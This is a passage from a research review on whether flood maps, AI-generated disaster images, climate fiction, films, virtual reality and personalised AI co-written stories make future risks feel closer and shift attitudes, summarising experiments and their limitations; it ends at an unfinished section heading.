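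Participants rated an invented town or somebody else's lake, and nobody asked them about their own risk or offered them a way to act on it. The experiment therefore doesn't conflict with the Spanish ones. A graph can make climate change look more serious without making people more willing to pay taxes.

Scenario-makers who show only binary data may also mislead readers into thinking that the lake changed suddenly. Liu and colleagues recommend showing the continuous data alongside the binary data where possible. The choice of threshold matters too, because a lake in northern Finland could warm by several degrees and still freeze every winter, and a graph of whether it froze would show no change.

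### A red dot on the map

A map of future flooding is also a kind of binary graph, since it shows every house as either inside or outside the flood zone. Governments and campaigners publish these maps because they believe people will take rising seas seriously once they see their own street under water.

Mildenberger, Sahn and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of using maps to communicate sea-level rise*, tested how such maps affected 1,243 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Virginia, New Jersey and Florida. Coast Reporter's *Are sea level rise maps sinking people's belief in climate change?* describes the design. All the participants lived within a mile of the edge of the projected flood zone, some inside it and some outside. A randomly chosen half saw an aerial map of their neighbourhood with a red dot on their own house.

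The map made people less worried that rising seas would harm them. Personal concern fell equally among Democrats and Republicans, and equally among homeowners and renters. Ferrer-Lozano, Loo and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Californian data in *Do Sea‑Level Rise Maps Backfire?*. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a great deal"), average concern there was 1.56 without the map and 1.31 with it, a fall of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

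This is easy to understand for people on the dry side. A man who has always felt vaguely uneasy about living near the bay relaxes when the map shows his house fifty metres from the water. If the map is right about his house, he has good reason to. But the map assumes one metre of sea-level rise, and a larger rise would move the edge of the flood zone inland, perhaps past his house. Official flood zones in the United States also divide properties into those inside and those outside. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* documents a concentration of building just outside these zones, where residents may think their property is safe and be less likely to buy flood insurance.

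But concern also fell among people whose homes were inside the projected flood zone, and the effect did not differ significantly between people inside and outside it, so reassurance about their own homes can't fully explain the drop. Some of those inside the zone may not have believed the map, which 19% of participants found not very credible or not credible at all. Others may have pictured something worse than the map showed. Mildenberger's own explanation, as reported by Coast Reporter, is that a bird's-eye view of a flood 75 years away is too abstract and draws attention to one small part of the problem.

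In a survey of more than 1,000 South Florida residents, described on PreventionWeb, people who saw flood maps were less likely than others to say that climate change was happening. The researchers suspected that homeowners of both political parties resisted the idea that rising seas would lower their property values because they had money at stake.

In a second experiment, with the 737 Californians in the sample, Mildenberger and colleagues instead told participants how much longer flooding would make journeys in their neighbourhood, which in some places was up to twenty minutes. The estimates combined flood projections with a model of how people drive around the Bay Area. This information did raise concern about personal harm, along with support for flood controls. The increase appeared among homeowners but not among renters, of whom there were only 98.

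The traffic result suggests that a better way to reach people whose own home appears safe is to show them flooding in the other places they depend on. The man fifty metres from the water still has to cross the flooded road to get to work, and his children's school or the local sewage plant may flood. If a map marks his house, he may check that one address and stop there.

The map also increased support for collective spending on adaptation, even though it made people less worried about themselves. It didn't make them more willing to contribute individually. The increase in support counts against the assumption that people must feel personally threatened before they will support measures such as a sea wall.

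Only about 3% of the households invited in the four states took part, so the participants may be unusual. But the 2035 Initiative's *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern* summarises an earlier Bay Area experiment in which personalised maps also lowered concern, though less so in areas facing extreme flooding. Maps of a whole city under water may work differently, since people don't have to look for their own house on them. Andrew Pershing, director of climate science at the research group Climate Central, told Coast Reporter that maps remain valuable to city planners. He added that the light blue often used for water can make a flood look shallow.

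### Pictures of flooded streets

A photograph of the street under water might work better than a map if maps are too abstract. *ClimateGAN (2021)* introduced software that adds a realistic flood to an ordinary street photograph, and its developers hoped that such images would make climate change feel less distant. *This Climate Does Not Exist*, a website from Mila, the Quebec AI institute, shows AI-generated pictures of climate impacts at an address the user chooses. Climate Central's similar project, *FloodVision*, combines street photographs with sea-level data. The group reports that realistic images have prompted awareness, concern and action, but this is its account of its own product.

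Climate Central bases the waterline in its pictures on projections for the place shown. ClimateGAN can add a flood to a picture of almost any street, even one at the top of a hill, so its pictures aren't evidence that a street will ever flood.

*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 Americans in total. Participants read a call for climate action, either alone or with an AI-generated image of a city hit by flooding or, in the later experiments, by wildfire or a hurricane. They then rated on a seven-point scale how willing they were to make personal sacrifices for the climate.

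In the first two experiments, realistic images made people more afraid, sad and guilty than simple drawings of the same disasters did, but also made them feel more strongly that someone was trying to pressure them. These reactions seem to have cancelled each other out, because neither experiment found that realistic images made people significantly more willing to make sacrifices than the text alone did.

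In the third experiment, people said where they thought the image came from. Average willingness was 4.8 among those who read only the text and 4.9 among those who took the image for a photograph. It was 4.3 among those who suspected AI or weren't sure, and 4.6 among those who saw the image labeled as AI-made. The 4.6 is not reliably different from the 4.8 for the text alone.

People decided for themselves whether to be suspicious, so the 4.3 may partly reflect attitudes they already held. Someone who distrusts climate campaigns may be both quicker to spot a fake and less willing to make sacrifices to begin with. A fairer comparison combines everyone who saw the unlabelled image. Only 148 people took it for a photograph, so if the three groups were of similar size, the combined average is about 4.5. That is still below the 4.8 for the text alone, so the image probably did some harm, but less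 than the gap between 4.3 and 4.8.

The cities in these images were fictional, and Bünzli and Eppler point out that a picture of somebody's own street might make the flood feel more real or might seem like a more blatant attempt at manipulation. The images also had the dramatic lighting typical of earlier AI pictures, which may have made them easier to recognize as AI-generated. Participants already rated climate risks as high whichever version they saw, so the pictures could add little to their awareness of the danger.

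### What a vivid scene costs in probability

A picture of a flooded street shows far more detail than any model has projected, such as the car by the kerb and the height of the water at the shop door. Each detail makes the scene easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as shown.

Suppose a writer describes a scene in a seaside town in the 2050s using five linked details. Each detail is 80% likely if the earlier ones have come true, a figure made up to show the arithmetic.

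| Detail | Chance, given the earlier details | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| The sea has risen by 30 cm | 80% | 80% |
| The town hasn't raised its sea wall | 80% | 64% |
| A severe storm arrives at high tide | 80% | 51% |
| Water comes over the wall | 80% | 41% |
| The corner shop floods | 80% | 33% |

The last figure is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.328. Each detail seems safe on its own, but the story is about twice as likely to contain an error as to be entirely correct.

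Readers tend to judge a story more likely when it includes more detail, even though added detail can't make it more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment they published in 1983, some students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The earthquake version received higher estimates, although every such flood in California is also a flood in North America. The earthquake makes the story easier to believe because it supplies a cause, but it also rules out every other way a flood could start.

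The arithmetic can mislead sceptics too. The corner shop could also flood because of heavy rain and a blocked drain, so its total chance of flooding is at least 33% and perhaps much higher. Someone who shows that the town will raise its sea wall has disproved the story without showing that the shop is safe. Adding detail is still risky, because one wrong detail can lead readers to reject the rest. This is a particular risk in personalised stories like those in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), in which American parents received letters from their future child.

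A scenario's author can still write vivid scenes, but should tell readers which details come from a model and which are invented, and should separate the chance of the general event from the chance of the particular story. The Glastonbury bulletin, for example, could have given the share of model runs with a serious heatwave in festival week and the share with one at any time that summer. Leaving out such numbers can change the message. *Decision‐making under flood predictions* acknowledges that its red-and-green maps, which gave no probabilities, might have suggested actual flooding rather than a risk of it.

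Often nobody has put a probability on a scenario's starting assumptions, as with the newest emissions scenarios, but an author can still say what follows if they hold. In the seaside town example, the author might add a caption saying that if the sea rises by 30 cm and the wall stays as it is, the shop has about an even chance of flooding as shown during the 2050s.

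## Do stories, films and virtual reality bring a future risk closer?

A picture of a flooded street doesn't show how the flood affects people. Novelists and film-makers add a character with something to lose, hoping that an audience who follow that character for an hour or two will feel that the danger is also theirs. Researchers have tested this with short stories, cinema films and virtual-reality headsets. Stories often stir emotion, but the feeling tends to fade within weeks, and the stories don't always make the future seem closer.

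### How a story might persuade people

In 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed that stories persuade through narrative transportation, meaning absorption in the story. Richter and colleagues want scenarios to produce this same absorption. With later additions, the account is as follows.

1. The story takes up the reader's attention, imagination and feelings.
2. This leaves little attention for arguing back. Somebody reading a leaflet about sea-level rise may query every figure, but somebody who wants to know whether a girl gets out of a flooded house probably won't stop to check the height of the water.
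3. The reader identifies with a character, sees events from that character's side and becomes readier to accept what the character believes.
4. The scenes stay in the memory rather as real experiences do, so beliefs that rest on them are hard to dislodge.
5. If the character copes with the danger, the reader may feel more able to cope with it too.

In Green and Brock's experiments, people read a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a girl to death in a shopping mall. The most absorbed readers agreed more with beliefs that fitted the story, such as the belief that psychiatric patients need closer supervision, and they noticed fewer passages that seemed false. But people who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more absorbing, so their absorption may not have caused their beliefs.

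Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, mostly support the idea that stories persuade. Bosone, Chevrier and Martinez (2023), in *When narratives speak louder than numbers*, cite two, one on health and one on persuasion in general, that link stories to stronger intentions and more behaviour change. The medium may also matter, since *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024) describes a 2015 meta-analysis of health stories that found a small effect for audio and video and a smaller effect for print that was not statistically significant.

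None of the five steps involves the danger feeling closer. A reader can be absorbed in a story about a flooded London in 2055 without feeling that 2055 is any nearer. For that, the reader also has to connect the story with their own life, and some people do. When the literary scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson surveyed 161 American readers of climate fiction, some described the characters as if they were their own descendants, according to Colby College's *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?*. However, Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on "The Influence of Climate Fiction" Published by Matthew Schneider-Mayerson* notes that these readers were younger, more liberal and more concerned about climate change than people who don't read such books, so they may already have been thinking about their descendants before they read the fiction.

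### Stories compared with facts

The preregistered UK experiment in *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* compared a story with plain information. It randomly assigned 1,085 adults to five groups. The first group read a story about George, who eats a vegan lunch for the climate and signs a petition asking his employer to aim for net-zero emissions. The second heard the same story as an audio recording, and the third watched it as a five-and-a-half-minute animation. The fourth read a scientific text of similar length about diet and energy, adapted from an IPCC report. The control group read about a day in George's life that had nothing to do with the environment.

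The scientific text did better than the written story. On a seven-point scale, support for climate policies averaged 4.78 among people who read the science and 4.45 among those who read either story about George. The gap is 0.21 SD, so a randomly chosen reader of the science has a 56% chance of supporting the policies more than a reader of the climate story. The science also strengthened intentions to act by about as much, and made people feel far sadder and guiltier than the story did.

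The animation did best on donations. Participants could give some of their £1 fee to an environmental charity, knowing that the researchers would pick five people and carry out their choices at twenty times the value. People who had watched the animation gave 47p on average, compared with 39p in the control group, a difference of 0.24 SD. This result is encouraging but fragile, because the overall test across the control group and the three versions of the story was not statistically significant, and viewers didn't give reliably more than people who had read the same story. The animation also didn't change people's intentions to act or their support for policies.

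Participants also rated how absorbed they were, for example whether they could picture themselves in the scene. The story scored no higher than the scientific text, and the animation no higher than the written version. If stories persuade people by absorbing them, this one had no advantage over the scientific text. The experiment tested this story fairly, but it is weak evidence about fiction in general because a better writer might have produced a different result. The story also takes place in the present, so it can't show whether fiction makes future risks feel closer.

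The same article reviews earlier comparisons, and their results are just as mixed. In one with 158 Americans, a story about a woman who cuts her waste led to more recycling and donating than information about waste did. In another, with 438 Americans, some participants read a story about Arctic warming harming Santa Claus and his reindeer. The stories in that experiment worked no better than information about the Arctic and may have made people less willing to help limit climate change.

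Bosone and colleagues also measured psychological distance. They gave 258 adults one of two messages of about 310 words on the environmental risks of air pollution, which they linked to climate change. In one, a city resident called Sacha described a flood that cut off the power, internet and mobile networks. The other gave statistics, such as the 24.9 million people displaced by climate disasters in 2019. Both ended with advice on reducing pollution.

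Readers of Sacha's account reported stronger intentions to change their habits than readers of the statistics, averaging 5.17 compared with 4.81 on a seven-point scale (0.27 SD). Among the 115 people who had not yet decided to change anything, the story also raised the sense that they could make a difference, from 4.34 to 5.16. This suggests that a story can strengthen people's sense of efficacy, which fits the last step of the theory.

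The article contradicts itself on distance. It states that the story made the risks feel closer and that higher scores mean greater distance, but it reports averages of 3.07 for the story and 2.61 for the statistics. Either somebody swapped the two labels or the story made the risks feel further away. The scale seems to run in the stated direction, because people who had already changed their habits scored lower, as one would expect. Until the authors clear this up, the experiment can't count as evidence that stories reduce distance.

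Stories usually differ from reports in both style and the use of characters. Banerjee and Momsen (2025), in *(Un-)scientifically Spun*, looked only at style. They had ChatGPT write short texts about the effects of carbon dioxide, each in a scientific and an unscientific version, and gave one to each of 2,346 Americans. They call these texts narratives, although none describes a person doing anything. On a scale from 0 to 100, texts about the harm raised people's average rating of how harmful carbon dioxide is from 64 to 70, while texts about the benefits lowered it from 65 to 46. The unscientific versions moved beliefs slightly further in some groups, mostly people who already leaned towards the text's conclusion, but several of these differences were borderline.

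Participants could then search pages of two-digit numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second one. Each page they solved earned €3 for a carbon-offset organisation, though there was only a 1% chance that the researchers would pay out. People who had just read about the benefits of carbon dioxide solved about 3.8 pages, and those who had read about the harm solved about 3.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A large change in belief therefore had no detectable effect on effort a few minutes later. Banerjee and Momsen suggest that long-held beliefs still determined how hard people worked.

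### Fiction about the future

*Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment to follow readers of climate fiction over time. The experiment used two very different short stories and had 1,671 American participants, who were already concerned about climate change. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* describes one of the stories, "The Tamarisk Hunter", as dystopian.

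The stories had small positive effects on several beliefs and attitudes about global warming. Literary Hub's *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction* reports that concern rose slightly right after reading, but the increase was no longer statistically significant within a month. Some of it may have lasted, but the result gives little support to the hope that fiction can change readers permanently.

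A cinema film is a more natural test of fiction's power than a short story read in an experiment. The story takes perhaps half an hour to read, and the participant may not enjoy it, while a film lasts longer, has music and special effects, and draws people who have paid to see it. But results from films are harder to interpret, because viewers choose to see them rather than being assigned at random.

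### An ice age in the cinema

In the film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down the current that carries warm water across the North Atlantic. A wave floods Manhattan, and the northern hemisphere soon enters a new ice age. Scientists at the time thought a shutdown was possible but an ice age was very unlikely.

In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) questioned 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, in eastern England, before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. Yet viewers came out thinking it less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetime, with the average falling from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Both changes are small, at roughly 0.2 and 0.1 SD respectively, but they are interesting because they go in opposite directions.

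The film may have been too far-fetched. Eleven viewers joined discussion groups a month later, and most didn't believe that its events could happen. One compared it to fantasy, "a million miles away", and Lowe and colleagues wonder whether a few familiar British sights might have helped. Viewers also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film isn't about. A general sense that humanity treats the planet badly would explain this better than a new understanding of the climate.

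Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, found something similar among 1,118 cinemagoers in six German cities. Before the film, 41.8% thought global climate change "very probable", and afterwards only 25.7% did. Most of those who shifted moved only to "rather probable", so few became sceptics. The researchers had expected the opposite. They argue that German viewers, who had pictured slow warming in faraway places, didn't know what to make of a sudden freeze in rich countries and so became less sure about climate change as a whole.

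The wording of the question may account for part of the drop. It referred to "climate change" without saying which kind, so viewers may have thought of hot summers before the film and frozen skyscrapers afterwards, without becoming any less certain about the summers. Still, only about 10% of the audience dismissed the film as pure fiction, and most thought that it exaggerated a scientific truth. Neither research team had a control group, so other influences during those two hours, such as having just answered the same questions, may have affected the answers.

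The Norwich and German results suggest that a more spectacular scenario does not necessarily feel more real. *The Day After Tomorrow* removed almost all the distance in time by setting its disaster in the present, yet it left viewers less sure that climate change was coming. A plausible heatwave at Glastonbury carries less risk, if any, of creating such doubt.

### Looking back from 2055

*The Age of Stupid* (2009) is closer to the kind of scenario campaigners make. The actor Pete Postlethwaite plays an old man living alone in 2055, after climate change has devastated the world. He watches documentary footage from 2008 and asks, "Why didn't we save ourselves when we had the chance?" The film-makers wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists.

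In *Lights, camera … action?*, Howell (2011) surveyed 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema just before and after the film, and reached 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later. The table shows the percentage who said they were very concerned or agreed with each statement.

| | Before | Just after | 10–14 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about climate change | 81.7 | 83.3 | 81.5 |
| I feel motivated to try to do something | 90.2 | 95.8 | 91.4 |
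| I can do something to prevent it getting worse | 85.7 | 93.6 | 87.8 |
| It's worth lobbying politicians about it | 89.0 | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| I do as much as I can | 64.5 | 52.8 | 57.7 |

Viewers felt more motivated and more able to help after the film, but both feelings had fallen back by the summer. Concern hardly changed, because most people had already chosen the highest answer on the scale. When Howell asked directly, 83% said the film had made them more concerned, but people who liked it may have wanted to give it credit. The share who thought lobbying worthwhile fell, probably for reasons unrelated to the film. A scandal over British members of parliament's expenses claims broke between the second and third surveys, and without a control group, Howell could not separate its effect from the film's.

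After the film, 71% of viewers thought it at least 66% likely that climate change would devastate the world in the way it showed by 2055. Nobody had asked them beforehand, so the figure can't show that the film convinced them. Viewers young enough to expect to be alive in 2055 reported no more new actions than those who would probably be dead. If the film worked by making viewers picture themselves in that future, the young should have reacted more strongly. Viewers may have thought of other people's futures instead, or the older ones may have thought of their grandchildren.

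Some viewers did say that the film had changed what they did. For example, 28% said they were trying harder to raise awareness among people they knew, and 22% said they had decided to cut back on holiday flights in the long term. Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications on individuals’ attitudes*, followed up 104 of the viewers about 15 months after the film. Twenty of them had said that, because of the film, they planned to take their 2009 holidays without flying. Nine of the twenty flew anyway, almost exactly as many as one would expect if the plan had made no difference. People who had other reasons for planning not to fly were much more likely to stick to their plan.

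The later survey also casts doubt on viewers' explanations of their own behaviour. Many who had said after ten weeks that they already washed clothes at 30°C or bought local food for reasons unrelated to the film said a year later that they did so because of it. They may have started doing more in the meantime, but it seems likelier that they misremembered. A campaign that asks viewers whether its film changed their habits will therefore probably overestimate the film's effect.

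### Who chooses to watch

*The Age of Stupid* drew an audience much more interested in climate change than *The Day After Tomorrow* did. In Norwich, only 5% of viewers went to *The Day After Tomorrow* because they were interested in climate or environmental films, and most went because they liked the trailer. In Germany, 36% of its viewers gave interest in the climate as a reason for going. At *The Age of Stupid*, 78% gave that reason, and 62% had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on climate change.

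A film's effects can be hard to detect in a committed audience, because people who already turn down the heating and avoid flying have little left to change. Among the Edinburgh viewers who were already doing the most, nine in ten took no new action because of the film. Five of the eleven who were doing the least took many new actions, but eleven people are too few to give more than a hint. The film might have had the most effect on people who would never have gone to see it.

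A film may also be less likely to do harm when its audience is engaged. These viewers mostly knew how to cut their emissions and believed it was worthwhile, so watching a catastrophe was less likely to leave them unsure what to do. The same film might have a worse effect on a less confident audience.

Dropout makes a study's sample even more selective. The people who answered Howell's last survey had been more concerned and more active from the start than those who dropped out, and even they were no more motivated after 15 months than before the film. The study had no control group, so it is possible that their motivation would have fallen further without the film.

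### Making the effect last

Albert (2023), an organisation that promotes sustainability in the screen industries, found similar fading when it reviewed research on climate content more broadly. It concluded that such content raises concern fairly easily but that any change in behaviour is usually short-lived. A participant in one of Lowe and colleagues' discussion groups in Norwich said that "the feelings fade" once everyday life resumes.

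Follow-up information seems to help people retain what they learned from a film, but not the motivation or concern it produced. In 2018, researchers showed a climate film to 129 people at two small American colleges (NAAEE, *Climate change film positively impacts student responses to climate change*). *Examining the Impact of Climate Change Film as an Educational Tool* reports that motivation, concern and understanding all rose straight after the screening. The researchers then gave some participants a website with more information about climate change. Nine weeks later, this group reported better understanding than the rest but was no more motivated or concerned.

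One response is repeated exposure, which Albert recommends. According to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson also argues for a constant flow of climate stories in many genres and media. The studies of single stories and films can't show whether each new story would add to the effect or whether people would eventually stop paying attention. Repetition still seems sensible, since advertisers use it for the same reason.

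Another approach is to have viewers act before the feeling fades. Someone who switches to a green electricity supplier on the way home only has to decide once, and the change lasts after the mood has passed, whereas giving up meat takes a new decision at every meal. Good intentions alone had little effect on the twenty people who had planned not to fly. Howell suggests asking audiences at the screening to make public pledges and to plan when and how they will act.

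### Flying over a flooded city

Unlike film, virtual reality surrounds people with a place and lets them move around in it. Santoso, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual reality reduces climate indifference by making distant locations feel psychologically close*, tested its effect on 163 students taking a university course about virtual reality. Each student heard a two-minute news report about a flood in the United States, either near their home state or far from it. Half wore a headset and flew over the place virtually, first at 1,200 feet and then at 400. The others looked at a still image of it on a screen. Neither group saw any flooding; they only heard about it in the news report.

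Students who used a headset to fly over faraway places were less indifferent about the climate than those who had seen a picture, by about half a standard deviation. They were also more frustrated about it, which the researchers consider useful because frustration tends to go with action. The headset groups felt more attached to the places but also more helpless, which is less useful. The effect on perceived risk for distant places was weaker and could have been due to chance.

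The headset had no such advantage for nearby places. Judging by the published averages, students who flew over a place near home appear to have been more indifferent than those who saw a picture of one, at roughly 4.9 compared with 3.5 on the researchers' scale. Virtual reality may therefore add little for a council that wants residents to worry about their own river.

Santoso and colleagues conclude that the headset made distant places feel psychologically close, but they inferred this from the students' writing and never asked them how close the places felt. Each student wrote a story about a person in the city who was at risk from climate change. Software then scored how abstract the words were, with more abstract wording counting as greater distance. On this measure the headset had a very large effect for faraway places, about 1.5 SD.

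That score depends on the link between distance and abstract thinking, which Calderon and colleagues found to be very weak across 78 laboratories. It also didn't detect real distance, since students who saw pictures of faraway cities didn't use reliably more abstract words than those who saw pictures of places near home. A simpler explanation is that students who had spent several minutes flying around New Orleans had more to describe. They could mention the river, the bridges and the rooftops, while those who had seen one picture had to use general terms. The headset groups also spent longer on the task, so some of the other effects may come from the extra time rather than the technology.

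The experiment is about distance in space, not time. The students flew over American cities as they look today and heard about floods in the news. It is an open question whether a headset can have the same effect for 2055 as it did for a distant city. That question is harder because a student can check that New Orleans exists but can't check a projection of the future. Researchers could let people fly over the same town as it is now and as a model projects it for 2055, for the same number of minutes, and then ask them directly how near that future feels.

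## Does it help to put people's own lives into the scenario?

People who watch a film about 2055 follow what happens to somebody else, and many never connect it with their own lives. Psychologists have tried to create that connection by making the participant the main character. In some experiments, people imagine themselves in a future disaster. In others, an AI system writes a story or letter based on their health, daily routine or child. These methods can make a risk feel more personal, but they have changed people's views of policy in only some experiments.

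### Imagining an event can make it seem likelier

The exercises rely on episodic future thinking, which means imagining oneself living through a specific future event. *Memory, Future Thinking, and the Self* describes the paper in which the psychologists Cristina Atance and Daniela O'Neill defined the term as seminal. A man who expects floods to become more common is thinking about the future in general terms. If he pictures himself driving as water rises over the bonnet, he is using episodic future thinking.

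Imagining an event can change how likely it seems, even when people learn nothing new. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also had to explain the victory, but this made no difference. Carroll proposed that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and that picturing an event makes it come to mind more easily.

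The effect had limits from the start. In Carroll's other experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

Imagining an event repeatedly seems to make it more plausible, at least if the event stirs emotion. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew, then combined these at random. A student might be given a friend, a phone and a baseball stadium, and asked to imagine a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral event involving all three within the next five years. The next day the students imagined some of these events once and others four times, and rated how plausible each was from 1 to 5. Unpleasant events averaged 2.27 after one attempt and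 2.77 after four, and pleasant ones 2.47 and 2.81. Ratings of neutral events hardly changed. The emotional events had seemed less plausible than the neutral ones at first, and repetition raised them to the same level. A future flood is also an unpleasant event, so a flood scenario might come to seem more plausible if people return to it several times than if they see it once. But the students imagined everyday events in the near future, and the effect may not extend to a disaster in 2050.

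*I Can See Clearly Now* (Bø and Wolff, 2020) tested the idea on climate risks with 170 psychology students in Bergen, Norway. Half of them imagined four scenes from their own future, including driving on a flooded road and swimming in a lake full of dangerous bacteria. The other half thought in general terms about how often floods and extreme temperatures might occur. The students who imagined scenes saw the events through their own eyes far more, averaging 5.88 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.24. But they rated their personal risk about the same as the other group did, at 4.75 compared with 4.89 for floods and 6.16 compared with 6.07 for extreme temperatures. *A Terrible Future*, an earlier experiment by Bø and Wolff about terrorist attacks, also found no effect.

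The wording of the Bergen question may explain part of this. Students had to say how risky it would be *if* they experienced more floods, so those who now thought floods more likely had no way to express it. Bø and Wolff describe one earlier experiment that measured risk as probability, in which imagining environmental problems raised perceived risk and led to greener behaviour. Imagination may therefore mainly change how likely a harm seems, and much less how bad it seems. The Bergen experiment was also too small to detect an effect much below half a standard deviation.

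### A tournament of seventeen exercises

Imagination did better in a much larger experiment. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 short exercises or to a control group that did none. Participants then rated whether they intended to do each of 12 actions more or less in future. These actions included eating vegan meals, flying less and donating to environmental groups.

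Six exercises strengthened these intentions. In order of effect, they were:

1. imagining oneself in a bad future that climate action could have prevented
2. writing a letter to a child one knows, as if for delivery in 2050
3. planning a personal action, such as driving less
4. listing the personal benefits of greener habits
5. imagining a fictional character in the preventable bad future
6. planning a collective action, such as volunteering

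The versions in which people imagined a good future are missing from the list. So are the carbon footprint exercises, which environmental agencies promote widely. They convinced people that the actions mattered more but didn't make them intend to do more.

People who imagined themselves in the bad future reported more fear and anger and saw climate change as a greater risk. But neither this exercise nor the others that relied mainly on thinking about the future made climate change feel closer in time, in space or socially, so a fall in psychological distance apparently didn't cause people's stronger intentions. Sinclair and colleagues suggest that anger helped, since it tends to push people to act. That is plausible, but the experiment varied the exercises and not the anger, so anger may have accompanied the stronger intentions without causing them.

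The ranking fits the idea that putting oneself in the story works better than putting a fictional character in it, but the researchers compared each exercise only with the control group. Chance could therefore account for some of the gap between first and fifth place.

Two other exercises did the most to make people willing to share climate news. Participants wrote a comment on why a headline mattered, either to themselves or to people they knew. Those who wrote about people they knew were the most willing to share, with intentions 16% higher than in the control group. Imagining oneself in a disaster had no reliable effect on sharing. Asking viewers which of their friends a scenario would affect may therefore be a better way to get them to talk about it.

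Some features of the tournament probably made the exercises look more effective than they are. The control group did nothing beforehand, while participants who had just spent several minutes describing their own suffering in a ruined climate could guess which answers the researchers hoped for. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and did so immediately. The researchers also recruited only people who believed in climate change and excluded those who denied that humans cause it. The people who wrote a letter to a child, an exercise also tested in a 63-country megastudy, took part in June 2024 and the control group in February, so participants weren't randomly assigned between those two groups. Sinclair and colleagues describe the effects of the best exercises as small to medium.

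### Writing the story with a machine

Many people find it hard to imagine their own future from scratch, and professional writers can't write a separate story for everybody. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps each person write a story about their own future. It divides the work among four AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions.

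1. The participant fills in a form about their life. For a story about medical care, this covered things like a health concern, a typical Friday afternoon and ways of coping with stress.
2. An agent called the Initializer uses the answers to write an opening, such as a phone call to a clinic.
3. The Predictor works out how the event would affect this particular person.
4. The Storyteller combines the opening and the effects into a plot. The participant sees only the opening.
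5. The participant continues the story. At each pause, the Autocompleter draws on the plot to suggest the next few words, which the participant can accept or ignore.

In two experiments the system made 23,496 suggestions, and participants accepted about one in six. Participants' own sentences contained more of the feelings, while the system's contained more of the places and objects. The researchers had instructed the system to stick to events because early testers disliked it when they typed "I was" and the system filled in an emotion they didn't have.

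In April 2026, 1,007 Americans took part in an experiment on science funding. One group worked with the system to write about needing a specialist and learning that the wait was 14 months because the hospital had lost a federal grant for training doctors. In August, another 894 people took part in an experiment on satellite security, in which one group co-wrote about a day when a cyberattack disrupted satellites. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story related to the topic, and the other used the same system to write about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours.

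The table gives the co-writers' advantage over each comparison group in standard deviations.

| Topic | Outcome | Compared with the expert story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Psychological closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding | Policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Satellite security | Psychological closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security | Policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

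A randomly chosen co-writer therefore has about a 60% chance of feeling closer to the risk than a randomly chosen reader of the expert story. This figure was almost the same for both topics, but the results for attitudes differed by topic. On satellites, a co-writer had about a 65% chance of holding a more supportive attitude than a reader. On science funding, the figure was only about 55%, and random variation could explain the 0.10.

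### Why satellites and not science?

Ashkinaze and colleagues think closeness changes attitudes most when people haven't yet made up their minds. In two years of US national news, they found 493 stories that mentioned science funding and 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Political ideology also predicted attitudes to science funding more strongly than attitudes to space cybersecurity.

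Co-writing also seemed to help more when participants knew less about the topic. In the first experiment, about half rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 out of 7. Co-writing improved their attitudes by 0.32 SD more than the expert story did, while the effect was about zero among the more familiar half. For satellites, the effect was 0.68 SD among less familiar participants and 0.47 SD among the rest, though that difference could be due to chance. If unfamiliarity matters this much, attitudes to climate change would be harder to shift, because most people have heard about it for years and many take their party's view of it.

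The choice of questions may also have affected the results. For satellites, participants used sliders to answer seven questions, such as whether they would oppose a politician who proposed cuts. There were only two questions about science, and one was how much people like the participant had benefited from American science over the past decade. A story about a future shortage of doctors gives people little reason to change their answer about the past decade.

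Some of the satellite effect probably came from participants learning how much they relied on satellites. About a third of those who gave a substantive answer about what had worked described discovering this reliance, often for card payments. One realised that never carrying cash "probably isn't a good idea". A plain leaflet could convey the same fact, but the fact alone seems unlikely to explain the effect, because the expert story also described the everyday effects of an attack and had less effect on its readers.

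### What the comparison stories leave open

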